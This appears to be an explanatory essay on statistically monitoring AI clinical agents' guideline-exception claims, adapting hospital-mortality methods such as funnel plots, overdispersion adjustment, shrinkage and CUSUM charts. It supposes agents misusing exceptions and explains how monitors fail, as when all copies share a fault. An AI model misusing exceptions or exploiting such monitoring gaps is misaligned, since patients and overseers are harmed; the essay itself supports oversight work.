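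A check can fail because staff record the characteristic differently, because it picks out different patients, or because the hospital treats those patients worse, in which case the ratio should be high. No statistical method separates these explanations, so someone has to investigate. This is easier in one respect with AI agents, because the same version can run at ten sites, whereas a hospital's coding and care are both its own. If the agent's O/E for frail patients is 1.0 at nine sites and 1.7 at the tenth, the cause is more likely to be the tenth site's records or patients than the agent's judgement. The comparison is imperfect because the agent reads those same records. Where staff leave out contraindications, the agent may also miss exceptions, so that *O* and *E* fall together.

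Aylin, Bottle and Jarman, who produced the ratios, replied that the size of the effect matters. Their 2009 paper, *Monitoring mortality*, accepts that poor coding affects the ratios but objects that the two-hospital example is extreme and artificial. In a later response, Bottle, Jarman and Aylin (2011) maintain that within a single year coding matters less than critics suspect, "despite occasional exceptions", and that a screening tool works whether a hospital's ratio is 118 or 122. Their unit depended mainly on a grant from the company that published the ratios, so they were not neutral. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* cites a finding that leaving out comorbidity altogether moved the ratio by more than 5 points in only 16% of English trusts. That is consistent with their reply, but the figure appears to come from the same unit's recalculations, so it is not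 independent confirmation. Mohammed and colleagues, for their part, had data from only four hospitals and asked for a larger study.

Both sides can be right. A shift of 5 points would still leave agent A, whose ratio is 182 on the hospitals' scale, well above expectation, and a few false alarms are acceptable if a high ratio only prompts somebody to read charts. The reply is much weaker where a computer turns the ratio directly into a reward, since no one looks into the occasional exceptions. It also relies on evidence from hospitals, whose coders follow national rules, whereas a clinic may have no rule for flagging frailty.

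The characteristics that pass Mohammed and colleagues' test seem to predict exceptions poorly. In the most comprehensive study of British exception reporting that Boeckxstaens and colleagues reviewed, patient characteristics such as gender and socioeconomic position explained only 2.7% of the variance. A model using only these characteristics would predict almost the same rate for every agent, so the O/E would add little to the raw rate.

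The unexplained 97.3% includes chance, differences in recording, and clinical facts such as allergies and past bleeds, as well as any misuse. Treating all of it as misuse would be similar to the "case-mix adjustment fallacy" described in *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients*, in which people attribute whatever the model leaves unexplained to the quality of care. The 97.3% figure also comes from comparing practices, not individual patients. If all practices had a similar share of patients with past bleeds, those bleeds could account for most of the exceptions within every practice and still explain none of the difference between practices.

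An agent's reference model therefore needs clinical detail, but sites record much of that detail differently. Laboratory results are probably the best place to start. A kidney function test gives much the same number at any site, and Bottle and colleagues report that a few such measurements can improve models of hospital deaths, though linking the computer systems is often difficult. Pharmacy records of the drugs a patient has collected are also hard for an agent to rewrite. Even these sources need the check for differences between sites, because a missing kidney test may mean a healthy patient at one clinic and a broken data feed at another.

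## Comparing agents with one another and with clinicians

An operator running many agents has to decide which ones to examine more closely. Ranking them by O/E ratio always puts some agent last, even if every agent is faultless, and it tends to put the smallest agents at both ends of the list. For example, an agent at a small clinic that makes 7 exception claims against 4 expected has a ratio of 1.75, so it would rank next to agent A from the previous section, which made 60 claims against 33 expected (1.82). An agent with 4 expected claims will make 7 or more about one time in ten by chance, but chance is a very unlikely explanation for agent A's excess.

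The statistician David Spiegelhalter recommended a different display, the *funnel plot*, in *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance* (2004). Each agent is a point, with its expected claims on the horizontal axis and its O/E ratio on the vertical axis. A level line marks a ratio of 1. Limits above and below it show how far chance would usually move the ratio of an agent whose true claim rate matches the expected rate, and they narrow as the expected count grows. Agents inside the limits are not ranked, so nobody has to explain why one agent came 14th of 30 rather than 13th.

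The limits follow from the variance used earlier for the z-score. If an agent judges as the reference does, its claims have mean *E* and variance *V*, the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over its patients. Dividing by *E* gives the ratio a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √*V*/*E*, so the limits are

1 ± *k*√*V*/*E*

where *k* is usually 2 (about 95% of faultless agents fall inside) or 3 (about 99.7%). When exceptions are rare, *V* is close to *E* and the limits are roughly 1 ± *k*/√*E*, so an agent needs four times as many patients to halve their width. For agent A, √30.4/33 is 0.167, which puts the limits for *k* = 3 at 0.50 and 1.50. An agent with the same kinds of patients but ten times as many of them would have limits of 0.84 and 1.16.

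This formula treats the count as normally distributed, which works badly for small numbers. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012) developed methods for England's hospital regulator. In *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, they give the example of two hospitals, each with 4 expected adverse events, where one has 1 event and the other has 16. The simple formula gives z-scores of −1.5 and 6, which makes the high count look much more extreme than the low one. They generally use 2(√*O* − √*E*) instead, which gives −2 and 4.

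### More variation than chance explains

Real agents will differ by more than chance alone would explain, even when none of them misuses exceptions. Statisticians call this *overdispersion*. For example, ten agents might have z-scores of −3.3, −2.6, −2.1, −1.0, −0.3, 0.4, 0.9, 2.1, 2.8 and 4.9, with agent A at 4.9. Six of the ten are more than 2 standard deviations from expectation, but by chance alone only one agent in twenty would be.

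To measure the excess, a statistician squares the z-scores and averages them. The average, called φ, should be about 1 if the scores vary only by chance. Here it is 6.0, but agent A alone contributes two-fifths of the sum of squares, so its own score affects the standard by which it will be judged. Spiegelhalter and colleagues deal with this by *Winsorising*, which means replacing the most extreme scores with their neighbours' values before averaging. Changing −3.3 to −2.6 and 4.9 to 2.8 lowers φ to 4.0.

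A φ of 4 means that the variance between agents is four times what chance predicts, so the standard deviation is twice as large and every z-score should be halved. Agent A's z-score falls from 4.9 to 2.45, which is outside the 2-standard-deviation limits but inside the 3-standard-deviation limits. About one in 70 agents with no real problem would be at least that far out in either direction, so Agent A is now a borderline case rather than a clear outlier. None of the other nine agents is now outside either set of limits.

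Multiplying the variance treats every agent's count as noisier than the formula implies. Alternatively, we can suppose that each agent has its own underlying ratio, with these ratios spread around 1 with standard deviation τ. The variance of an agent's O/E is then its chance variance plus τ². The table gives the upper limit on O/E at *k* = 3 for agents with agent A's patient mix. Among agents averaging about 280 expected claims, the two adjustments allow for the same amount of variation overall.

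| Expected claims | Chance only | Variance multiplied by 4 | τ of 0.1 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.44 | 3.88 | 2.47 |
| 33 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| 330 | 1.16 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| 3,300 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.30 |

Agent A, with a ratio of 1.82, is an outlier under the additive adjustment but not under the multiplicative one. The reverse is true of an agent with 3,300 expected claims and a ratio of 1.2, which has made 660 more claims than expected. Spiegelhalter and colleagues usually prefer the additive adjustment, because real funnels tend to stop narrowing once institutions get large.

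The choice between multiplied and added limits has mattered for a real hospital. Spiegelhalter and colleagues plotted deaths among emergency admissions at 168 English trusts in the third quarter of 2006. Mid Staffordshire, where inspectors later found poor care, was outside the added limits but inside the multiplied ones, which used double the usual standard error, as in the example here. Significance's *Stafford Hospital* reports that two ways of setting limits for England's official mortality index also differ considerably in how many trusts they mark as unusual.

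The argument for widening the limits is that much of the extra variation has innocent causes. Case-mix models omit some relevant factors, sites keep records differently, and with enough patients even trivial differences become statistically significant. After the family doctor Harold Shipman murdered more than 200 of his patients, researchers piloted a system to monitor doctors' death rates with only rudimentary risk adjustment. Many doctors had raised rates for blameless reasons, such as caring for old people in care homes. Reviewers who keep investigating false alarms like these will soon stop taking signals seriously.

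But φ measures variation from every cause, including misuse. Suppose half of a large group of agents, each with patients like agent A's, claim 50% more exceptions than they should, while the other half claim the right number. Each over-claiming agent has a z-score of about 3. The group's φ is about 5.7, and adjusting for it cuts that score to about 1.25, too low to prompt an investigation. Winsorising does little to help because it is meant for a few outliers, not for half the group.

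Sheila Bird, a statistician who responded to the paper by Spiegelhalter and colleagues, made a related complaint. She thought the regulator had accepted overdispersion as a nuisance, whereas overdispersion "should reduce" because doctors who monitor their own specialty usually grow more alike as good practice spreads. She also pointed out that the hospitals' deaths after stroke fitted a funnel plot without widened limits, unlike their deaths among all emergency admissions. This single comparison suggests that there is less unexplained variation between hospitals when the patient group is narrower.

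I would therefore treat φ as a finding to investigate. An operator can draw a separate funnel for each guideline, improve the case-mix model and check whether φ falls. If adding kidney function to the model lowers φ from 4 to 1.5, case mix explained most of the excess variation. If φ stays at 4, the operator doesn't know what is causing the excess, and should have clinicians review claims from agents across the whole range of claim rates before widening the limits to allow for it. Once reviewers have found a set of agents sound, the variation among those agents is a much safer basis for the limits applied to the rest.

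### Testing hundreds of agents at once

Even perfectly drawn limits produce false signals when an operator tests many agents. If 500 faultless agents face two-sided 5% limits, about 25 will fall outside them by chance. Spiegelhalter and colleagues criticise HealthGrades, an American rating company, over this problem. It gave hospitals one star or five if they fell outside a central 90% range, and reported that 10% to 15% of hospitals got one star. Chance alone would give 5% of hospitals one star, so between a third and a half of the one-star hospitals may have been ordinary.

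Limits strict enough to make even one false signal unlikely among 500 agents would also miss most real over-claiming. *False discovery control* instead limits the share of signals that are false. In the usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the statistician lists the agents' p-values (how often chance would produce a result at least as extreme) from smallest to largest. To keep false signals to about 10%, she compares the smallest with 0.1 × 1/500, the next with 0.1 × 2/500, and so on. She then finds the last p-value below its threshold and flags that agent and all those before it. If the last is the 20th, whose threshold is 0.004, she flags 20 agents. Chance would give about two of 500 faultless agents a p-value that low, so about two of the 20 are probably false signals.

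Agent A, with an adjusted z-score of 2.45, has a p-value of about 0.014. It would be flagged only if at least 71 other agents had p-values that low. Ian Hunt, another respondent to the hospital paper, raised this loss of power and doubted that the regulator's methods could detect moderate or developing problems.

A threshold that depends on everyone else's results is also hard to explain to the people it affects. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that keeping false signals below 10% generally led to a p-value threshold near 0.001, so the regulator fixed the threshold at 0.001.

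These corrections don't help if the reference is wrong for every agent. In the previous section, a panel sample with 50 warranted exceptions left an error of about 14% in the expected rate. If the reference were 14% too low and all 500 agents had patients like agent A's, the 5% limits would produce about 80 false signals instead of 25, nearly all of them for over-claiming. A cluster of signals on one side of the funnel is therefore a reason to check the reference before checking the agents.

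### Sites too small to judge alone

An agent with 4 expected claims is almost impossible to assess individually. If it claims exceptions at twice the right rate, it will still stay inside the 3-standard-deviation limits roughly 70% of the time. Under-claiming is even harder to detect. The lower limit is below zero until the expected count passes about 8, so even an agent that never claims an exception stays within the limits. With agent A's mix of patients, it takes about 250 decisions to reach 8 expected claims.

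Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, found the same problem in simulations based on Bavarian hospitals. They tested charts that follow results patient by patient on deteriorations that raised the odds of a bad outcome by 50% to 200%. In small hospitals, with 7 relevant patients a year, most charts gave no signal within the year. The charts did much better in hospitals with 105 patients, where the best chart detected over 99% of deteriorations for a common problem.

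*Shrinkage* is a more cautious way to handle small numbers. It moves each agent's ratio towards the group average, and further when the agent has less data. The weight on the agent's own ratio is τ²/(τ² + *s*²), where *s* is the chance standard deviation of its O/E. With τ at 0.1, the small clinic's ratio of 1.75 gets a weight of 4% and shrinks to 1.03. Agent A's ratio of 1.82 gets a weight of 26% and shrinks to 1.22. An agent with the same ratio but 330 expected claims would get a weight of 78% and shrink to 1.64.

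The method also guards against treating one lucky year as normal. In 2004 the English government told hospitals to reduce infections with MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant bacterium, from their level in a single baseline year. According to Spiegelhalter and colleagues, Taunton and Somerset had 37 cases in 2002-03, only 23 in the baseline year, and then 40, 41 and 38 in the next three years. It missed its target in three years out of four, largely because its baseline was so low. The researchers recommend averaging several years or shrinking the baseline towards what other hospitals achieved.

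A shrunken ratio close to 1 shows that an agent has little data, and an operator would be wrong to take it as evidence that the agent has no problem. The small clinic's 1.03 is mostly the group's average. For AI agents, pooling data across clinics is often better, because the same version may be running at dozens of small ones. Twenty-five clinics with 4 expected claims each have 100 in total, which is enough to detect a 50% excess in the version as a whole. The pooled data still won't show which clinic, if any, has a problem of its own.

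### What counts as a peer

While a hospital's peers are other hospitals, an AI agent's peers could be copies of itself, its earlier versions, models from other developers or human clinicians. Each comparison is suited to a different question.

Copies of one agent share a model and a configuration, so a difference between them probably comes from the site: its patients, its records or its software. Comparing copies can therefore help find a clinic that has stopped recording frailty, but it can't reveal a fault they all share, because a reference fitted to their pooled records builds any shared over-claiming into the expected count. If 50 copies with patients like agent A's all claim twice as many exceptions as they should, they make 1,650 unwarranted claims in total, yet the funnel plot looks ideal, with every ratio close to 1, φ near 1 and hardly any points outside the limits. The plot looks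 just as good if every copy misses half of the exceptions it should claim, and a reward based on an agent's rank among its copies would not penalise either fault.

For the same reason, agreement among one model's answers to medical questions is weak evidence that they are correct. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight candidate answers agreed on more than half of the questions in each of three medical question sets. Between 13.4% and 22.3% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

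An operator can check whether an update has changed an agent's behaviour by running the old and new versions on the same stored cases. This comparison needs no case-mix model and can be unusually precise. Suppose the old version claims 30 exceptions in 1,000 cases and the new one claims 45. If these were different patients, the z-score for the difference would be about 1.7. But if the cases are the same and the versions agree on 25 claims, the new version makes 20 claims that the old one doesn't, and the old one makes 5 that the new one doesn't. The z-score is then (20 − 5)/√(20 + 5), or 3. Clinicians can read the 25 disputed cases and decide which version was right, but this review will miss errors that both versions make.

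Models from other developers are somewhat more independent peers than copies of the same model, but their errors can still be highly correlated. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unknown quantities. In one data set, errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. If the errors of every pair among *n* peers correlate at *r*, averaging the peers is equivalent to averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. At *r* = 0.59, that number never exceeds 1.7, however many peers are included.

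Other studies have also found that models tend to make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered over 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that nine models from seven families were worth about two independent votes.

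The average correlation between models can understate how often they all err together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on about 3% of questions, far more often than their pairwise correlations predicted. The gap remained even with only one model from each developer.

There is less clinical evidence. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic, and all seven failed the same 11. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. However, the researchers had picked cases they expected the systems to fail, so joint failures were likely. Pairs of systems agreed on passing or failing 74.4% of the time, modestly more than the 66.8% expected if their failures had been independent. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions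 in clinical large language models* (2026), all 34 models got the riskiest radiology question wrong.

None of these studies measured exception claims, so it is unknown how far agents from different developers share a tendency to over-claim or under-claim. ClinEdge's graders noted that the systems leaned towards overtreatment, which suggests that they may under-claim. An agent that overtreats would tend to follow a guideline that calls for a drug or an operation when it should claim an exception. If most models do this, comparing them with one another would hide the under-claiming.

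A different brand name is a poor guide to whether a peer's errors are independent of the agent's. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that, contrary to expectation, a checker from another model family did not share fewer errors with the model it checked. Pairing a hesitant model with a decisive one made more difference. An operator choosing peers would do better to run the candidates on cases that a panel has already judged and pick those whose mistakes overlap least with the agent's.

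Patients would probably care most about how an agent compares with human clinicians, and this comparison shows whether the agent departs from current practice. Clinicians and agents also tend to fail for different reasons. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that doctors' errors are linked to fatigue and to diagnoses they have seen recently, while language models invent content and change their answers when the same facts are reordered. But models learn largely from text that people wrote, and may have picked up some of the same bad habits. The paper therefore recommends measuring how much their errors overlap on the same cases.

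Clinics may send simple patients to the agent and keep difficult ones for doctors, which would distort a comparison of their rates. Having both decide the same cases avoids this problem and also shows how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose clinicians and an agent each decide 300 cases without seeing the other's answers, and a separate panel finds that each made 30 errors. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 3 cases. If both are wrong on 15, clinicians working at that standard would miss half of the agent's mistakes when checking its decisions.

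## Detecting a change in an agent's rate over time

The comparisons so far cover a finished set of decisions, such as agent A's 1,000 patients, with 60 claims against 33 expected. An operator would rather learn of a change soon after it happens, but repeating the comparison at shorter intervals gives either slow detection or frequent false alarms.

Suppose agent A's 1,000 patients arrive over a year, so that a typical month brings 75 simple patients and 8 complex ones, with 2.7 expected claims. The agent at first judges as the reference does, but then its odds of making a claim double for every patient. With limits of 2 standard deviations, the operator investigates any month with 6 or more claims. The operator catches the change in under three months on average, but an unchanged agent also reaches 6 claims about one month in twenty, so 100 unchanged agents would produce about five false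 alarms a month. With limits of 3 standard deviations, the threshold rises to 8 claims, which an unchanged agent reaches only about once in 19 years. But the changed agent reaches it only one month in eight, so detection takes about eight months.

Monthly checks are slow to detect a change because each one uses only that month's claims. Five claims in a month is within the limits, but five a month for half a year adds up to 30 when 16 were expected, which would rarely happen by chance. The operator could instead test the running total after every patient, but over hundreds of tests the total is much more likely to cross a limit by chance.

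A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart adds up evidence from one case to the next and uses a limit that accounts for repeated checks. The statistician E. S. Page devised it for factories in 1954. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) adapted it for surgeons in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, since patients differ far more than factory parts do.

### Scoring each decision

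The operator first chooses a change worth detecting and expresses it as an odds ratio, *Q*. If *Q* is 2, the chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds of a claim. A patient's probability of a claim would then rise from the expected *p* to *Qp*/(1 − *p* + *Qp*), which is from 2% to 3.9% for a simple patient and from 15% to 26.1% for a complex one.

Every decision is a little evidence about which set of probabilities is right. A claim for a simple patient is 1.96 times as likely if the odds have doubled (3.9% against 2%), and a decision without a claim is 0.98 times as likely (96.1% against 98%). Taking logarithms of these ratios lets the operator add the evidence up. In the compact form that Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, uses, the weight of a decision is

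*W* = −log(1 − *p* + *Qp*) + *y* log *Q*

where *y* is 1 if the agent claimed an exception and 0 if it did not. For *Q* = 2, a claim adds 0.67 for a simple patient and 0.55 for a complex one. A decision without a claim subtracts 0.02 or 0.14. A claim for a simple patient counts for more because the reference expected it less.

The running score starts at 0. After each decision, the program adds the weight and replaces any negative result with 0:

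*C* = max(0, previous *C* + *W*)

The chart signals when *C* reaches a limit, *h*. Eight decisions might go like this:

| Decision | Patient | Claim? | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple | No | −0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | Complex | Yes | +0.55 | 0.55 |
| 3 | Simple | No | −0.02 | 0.53 |
| 4 | Simple | Yes | +0.67 | 1.21 |
| 5 | Complex | No | −0.14 | 1.07 |
| 6 | Simple | Yes | +0.67 | 1.74 |
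| 7 | Complex | No | −0.14 | 1.60 |
| 8 | Complex | Yes | +0.55 | 2.15 |

Four claims in eight decisions is a lot, but the score is still less than half the limit of 4.5. If the agent made no claims for the next 109 simple patients, the score would return to 0. It takes 34 simple patients without a claim to cancel the effect of one claim for a simple patient. Since the reference rate is only one claim per 50 simple patients, an unchanged agent's score keeps returning to 0, while a changed agent's score tends to climb.

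Without the floor at 0, an agent's score could fall well below 0 during ordinary operation. After 1,000 ordinary decisions, agent A's score would average about −9, and a change in its rate at that point would have to bring the score back up to 0 before anyone noticed the change.

A simpler chart could add up observed minus expected claims, giving each decision a weight of *y* − *p*. Steiner and colleagues compared this chart with their own for heart surgery, setting both to give a false alarm once in 9,600 patients on average. When the odds of death doubled, their chart detected the change after an average of 215 patients, compared with 485 for the simpler chart. They cite a proof that no other weights detect the chosen change faster than theirs for the same rate of false alarms.

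Their data also show why the expected probabilities matter. Among 6,994 operations at one British centre, 6.6% of patients died within 30 days, compared with only 2.5% of the trainee surgeons' patients. A chart that ignored risk signalled in about March 1995 that the trainees were doing better than their peers. The risk-adjusted chart showed them performing as expected, because they had operated on lower-risk patients. For one experienced surgeon, the unadjusted chart falsely signalled worse performance late in 1994, and that signal also disappeared after adjustment. The trainees' results also looked better because a consultant took over when an operation ran into serious trouble, and the case then counted as the consultant's. An agent's chart would be similarly flawed if patients whom the agent escalates dropped out of its record.

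### Detecting too few claims

A second chart, with *Q* set to 0.5, is designed to detect a halving of the odds. Its weights have the opposite signs to those of the first chart. For a simple patient, a decision without a claim adds 0.01 and a claim subtracts 0.68. For a complex patient, the figures are 0.08 and 0.62. Steiner and colleagues recommend running both charts, partly because the first becomes less sensitive when the expected rate is too high. If the second chart signals, they advise re-estimating the expected rate.

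Under-claiming takes a long time to detect where exceptions are rare. Seven claims in a row for simple patients would push the upper chart past 4.5, but the lower chart would reach 4 only after about 400 simple patients in a row without a claim. The absence of a claim is weak evidence of under-claiming because the reference already predicts no claim for 98% of simple patients, and halving the odds of a claim raises that only to 99%.

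With agent A's mix of patients and limits of 4.5 and 4, the upper chart takes about 350 decisions on average to detect a doubling of the odds, and the lower chart takes about 650 to detect a halving. These figures for agent A, and those below, are approximations from the theory of such charts. Even if an agent stopped claiming exceptions altogether, the lower chart would take about 240 decisions to signal.

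The upper chart also detects changes more slowly when events are rarer. With the limits that Jones and Steiner used (one false alarm per 1,000 patients), a chart took an average of 81 patients to detect a doubling in the odds of death where 12.2% of patients normally died, 110 where 6.6% did and 148 where 3.5% did.

An operator who worries more about under-claiming can accept more false alarms on the lower chart. For agent A, lowering the chart's limit from 4 to 3 would cut the average delay from about 650 decisions to 450, but cause a false alarm about every 3,400 decisions instead of every 10,000. That may well be a good trade for the anticoagulant guideline, where a missed exception could mean giving the drug to someone with a recent brain bleed.

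### Choosing the limit

The *average run length* is the average number of cases before a chart signals. It should be long when nothing has changed, since every signal is then a false alarm, and short when something has. A higher limit lengthens both. For agent A's patients, the upper chart performs roughly as follows:

| Limit *h* | Decisions between false alarms | Decisions to detect doubled odds |
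|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,300 | 210 |
| 4.5 | 12,000 | 350 |
| 6 | 55,000 | 480 |

Raising the limit by 1.5 makes false alarms about five times rarer and delays detection by only about 140 decisions, because scores are logarithms. At a score of 4.5, the recent decisions are 90 times as likely under doubled odds as under the expected odds, and at 6 they are about 400 times as likely. With a limit just under 5, the chart gives about as many false alarms as the monthly check with 3-standard-deviation limits, but it detects the change in under five months instead of eight.

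Steiner and colleagues note that there is no standard false-alarm level comparable to the 5% significance level of ordinary tests, so the operator has to choose an average interval between false alarms and then find the limit that produces it. One method divides the range from 0 to the limit, *h*, into small steps. With 60 steps to the unit, a limit of 4.5 becomes 270 steps, and a claim for a simple patient raises the score by 40 steps. The statistician calculates the probability of moving from each step to every other, given the mix of patients, and solves a set of linear equations for the average time to reach the limit. The other method is simulation, in which a program draws patients at random from past records, gives each a claim with the expected probability and records when the chart signals. It repeats this thousands of times with different limits.

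The average number of decisions between false alarms can make a chart seem more reliable than it is. Gombay, Hussein and Steiner (2011), in *Monitoring binary outcomes using risk-adjusted charts*, point out that run lengths are heavily skewed, so more than half of false alarms come before the average. If agent A's chart averages 12,000 decisions between false alarms, about one such chart in ten will give a false alarm within the first 1,300. They also simulated a rise in the odds of death that began only after patient 9,000. In as many as 70% of runs, the chart had given a false alarm before the rise began.

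Their simulations also suggest that the figure of 9,600 patients may be too high. With the same limit of 4.5, three-quarters of the runs without a change had ended by patient 9,751, which implies an average nearer 7,000 for a distribution of this shape. The simulations used patients from all seven years of the data, whereas the original calculation used the first two, so a different mix of patients may explain some of the gap. Wittenberg found that a changed mix can almost double the number of false alarms. An operator should therefore check a limit by simulation on the agent's own patients instead of copying 4.5 from the surgical literature.

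### Tests that cap the chance of a false alarm

A CUSUM chart that runs long enough is certain to give a false alarm. If false alarms would cause serious problems, an operator may prefer a test that caps the chance of ever giving one.

The *sequential probability ratio test* adds up the same weights but has no floor at 0. It stops when the sum reaches either an upper limit, which indicates that the odds have changed, or a lower limit, which indicates that they have not. If the operator keeps only the upper limit and sets it at 3.0 (the logarithm of 20), the chance of ever reaching it without a real change is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts and however often anyone looks. Statisticians call a test with this property *anytime-valid*. The guarantee depends on the expected probabilities being right.

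Such a test works best when any change in the agent's rate is present from the start. If agent A's rate changed after 1,000 ordinary decisions, its total would first have to climb back from about −9, so detection would take roughly 1,100 decisions instead of 350.

Gombay and colleagues propose tests that run for a fixed number of patients and then start again. One resembles the z-score from the earlier comparisons, recalculated after every patient. Because it is checked so often, its limit has to rise from the usual 1.96 to 3.30 to keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5% over 9,600 patients. Doubling the period to 19,200 patients raises the limit only to 3.32. This test gives old decisions the same weight as new ones, so a long good record makes a late change harder to detect. Another of their tests avoids this by looking for the largest rise since any earlier point.

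Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied the sequential probability ratio test retrospectively to two British scandals. The first was children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, for which they had data on patients under a year old from 1984 to 1995. The test could have raised an alarm once a national register of heart surgery for 1991 had been published. The second was Harold Shipman, whose patients aged 65 and over they followed from 1979 to 1997. The same test could have raised an alarm about him in 1985 or not until 1997, depending on the source of the data and whom they compared him with.

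This is evidence that the test can detect very bad performance, but the researchers already knew where to look. They also tested a team of London heart surgeons and found no significant departure from expected performance. That result is reassuring about false alarms, but one team is too small a sample to estimate how often they would occur across a whole country.

### Results from Danish hospitals

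*Use of risk-adjusted CUSUM charts to monitor 30-day mortality in Danish hospitals* (Rasmussen, Ulrichsen and Nørgaard, 2018) describes a system in routine use. In 2015 it covered all Danish public hospitals, grouped into 24 units, and 441,352 admissions for the 77 diagnoses that accounted for about 80% of deaths. The researchers used the previous year's admissions to estimate each patient's risk of death. They set the charts to detect a 50% increase in the odds of death and chose limits by simulation so that each unit would have one false alarm in 25 years.

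In the median unit, the charts would take an estimated 50 days (range 40 to 92) to detect such an increase, including the 30 days needed to learn whether a patient had survived. The hospitals got their charts about three months late, because the researchers had to obtain and analyse the data. For example, one unit's chart signalled in late February, but nobody analysed the signal until June.

The charts gave eight alarms that year. With 24 units and one false alarm per unit every 25 years, about one would be expected by chance. The excess could reflect real deterioration or errors in the risk model, which used one formula for all hospitals despite possible differences in coding. The paper follows up one alarm in detail and leaves the other seven unexplained. Deaths were higher than expected in two groups, patients with hip fractures and patients with the lung disease COPD. Other measures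 of quality later pointed to problems in both groups, which makes this alarm fairly credible.

### When the expected rates are wrong

All these run lengths hold only if the expected probabilities are right. Jones and Steiner found that estimating them from about 50 deaths could nearly halve the interval between false alarms. The time to detect doubled odds varied less, from 86 to 125 patients.

They suggest allowing for this error when setting the limit. The statistician draws many random samples from the available records, calculates the limit required for each sample, and picks one high enough to keep false alarms at or below the intended rate in 95% of the samples. With 100 deaths to estimate from, the limit rose from 2.71 to 2.84, which slows detection slightly.

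However, this probably understates the problem. In the procedure Jones and Steiner describe, estimation error affected the limit, but they tested that limit on patients scored with the true risk model. A chart in actual use has to take its weights from the estimated model too. A panel with 50 warranted exceptions leaves an error of 14% in the expected rate. If agent A's expected rate were too low by that much, a chart with a limit of 4.5 would give a false alarm about every 4,000 decisions instead of every 12,000. Their study also assumed that the model left out no important patient characteristics, which is unlikely to hold for a model of exceptions.

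Steiner and colleagues let the weights vary by refitting their risk model to 1,000 random samples of the first two years' operations and redrawing the charts each time. The trainees' chart stayed within its limits even at the extremes, while the experienced surgeon's briefly crossed the upper limit in mid-1995 in the most unfavourable samples. An operator can do the same for an agent. If a signal disappears in a large share of the redrawn charts, the reference needs more data before anyone attributes the signal to the agent.

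### Charting an AI agent

An agent's exception claims can be charted sooner than surgical deaths. Each claim is recorded when the agent makes it, so there is no 30-day wait for an outcome, and the expected probability can be calculated from data that existed before the patient arrived. Charting claims would therefore avoid most of the delay in the Danish system.

Agents can also make far more decisions than surgeons. A limit of 4.5 gives agent A's clinic a false alarm about every 12 years, but an agent with the same kinds of patients and 1,000 decisions a day would have one about every 12 days. The operator should therefore choose the interval between false alarms in calendar time. At 1,000 decisions a day, a limit of about 10 gives one false alarm in ten years, and the chart would still detect doubled odds within about 900 decisions, which is less than a day's work.

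At such volumes, the accuracy of the reference matters more than the number of patients. If the expected rate were 14% too low, the same chart would give a false alarm about every five months instead of every ten years. Innocent differences between sites would also make false alarms more frequent. The full formula in Steiner and colleagues partly remedies this by letting the operator choose which two odds ratios to compare. For instance, a chart that tests an odds ratio of 2 against 1.2 would treat a 20% increase in the odds as normal.

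Surgeons' results may change gradually and for unnoticed reasons, whereas an agent's behaviour can change overnight when the developer updates the model. The operator usually knows the date of the update, and should start a new chart for each version. This situation also suits the sequential probability ratio test, since a fault in the new version would be present from its first decision. A CUSUM chart can get a head start if its score begins halfway to the limit instead of at 0, which Rasmussen and colleagues mention as a conventional choice. For agent A, this would cut the average time to detect doubled odds from about 350 decisions to 220. But a sound version would have about an 8% chance of a false alarm before its score first fell to 0.

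An update can also change every copy of an agent at once. Suppose 50 clinics use the same version and each sees 20 patients a week, with agent A's mix. A separate chart at each clinic would take about 17 weeks on average to detect doubled odds, while one chart for all 50 would take two or three days. But the combined chart will barely move if the problem is confined to one clinic, so the operator needs both kinds. Separate charts also add up to many false alarms: if 500 agents each have one false alarm every 12 years on average, the operator will get about 42 a year. If 40 charts signal in the week after an update, the operator probably has one event to investigate rather than 40.

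If the operator starts a new chart for each version, frequent updates can prevent a change in the rate from being detected. A clinic that sees 20 patients a week and gets a configuration change every month would restart its chart every 80 or 90 decisions, which is usually far too few to detect a doubling of the odds. The operator can avoid this by also keeping one chart that continues through the updates. That chart can't be used to identify which version is at fault, but it retains the evidence from before each update.

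After an alarm, Steiner and colleagues would reset the score to 0 once somebody has changed the process, to see whether the change worked. The Danish researchers did not reset their charts after alarms, because the analysis came months later, and they planned to start again each January with a new risk model. If an agent's claims arrive without delay, it makes sense to reset the score once reviewers have found the cause and the operator has corrected either the agent or the reference. Resetting it only because somebody has acknowledged the alarm would let a faulty agent make about 350 more decisions before the next alarm.

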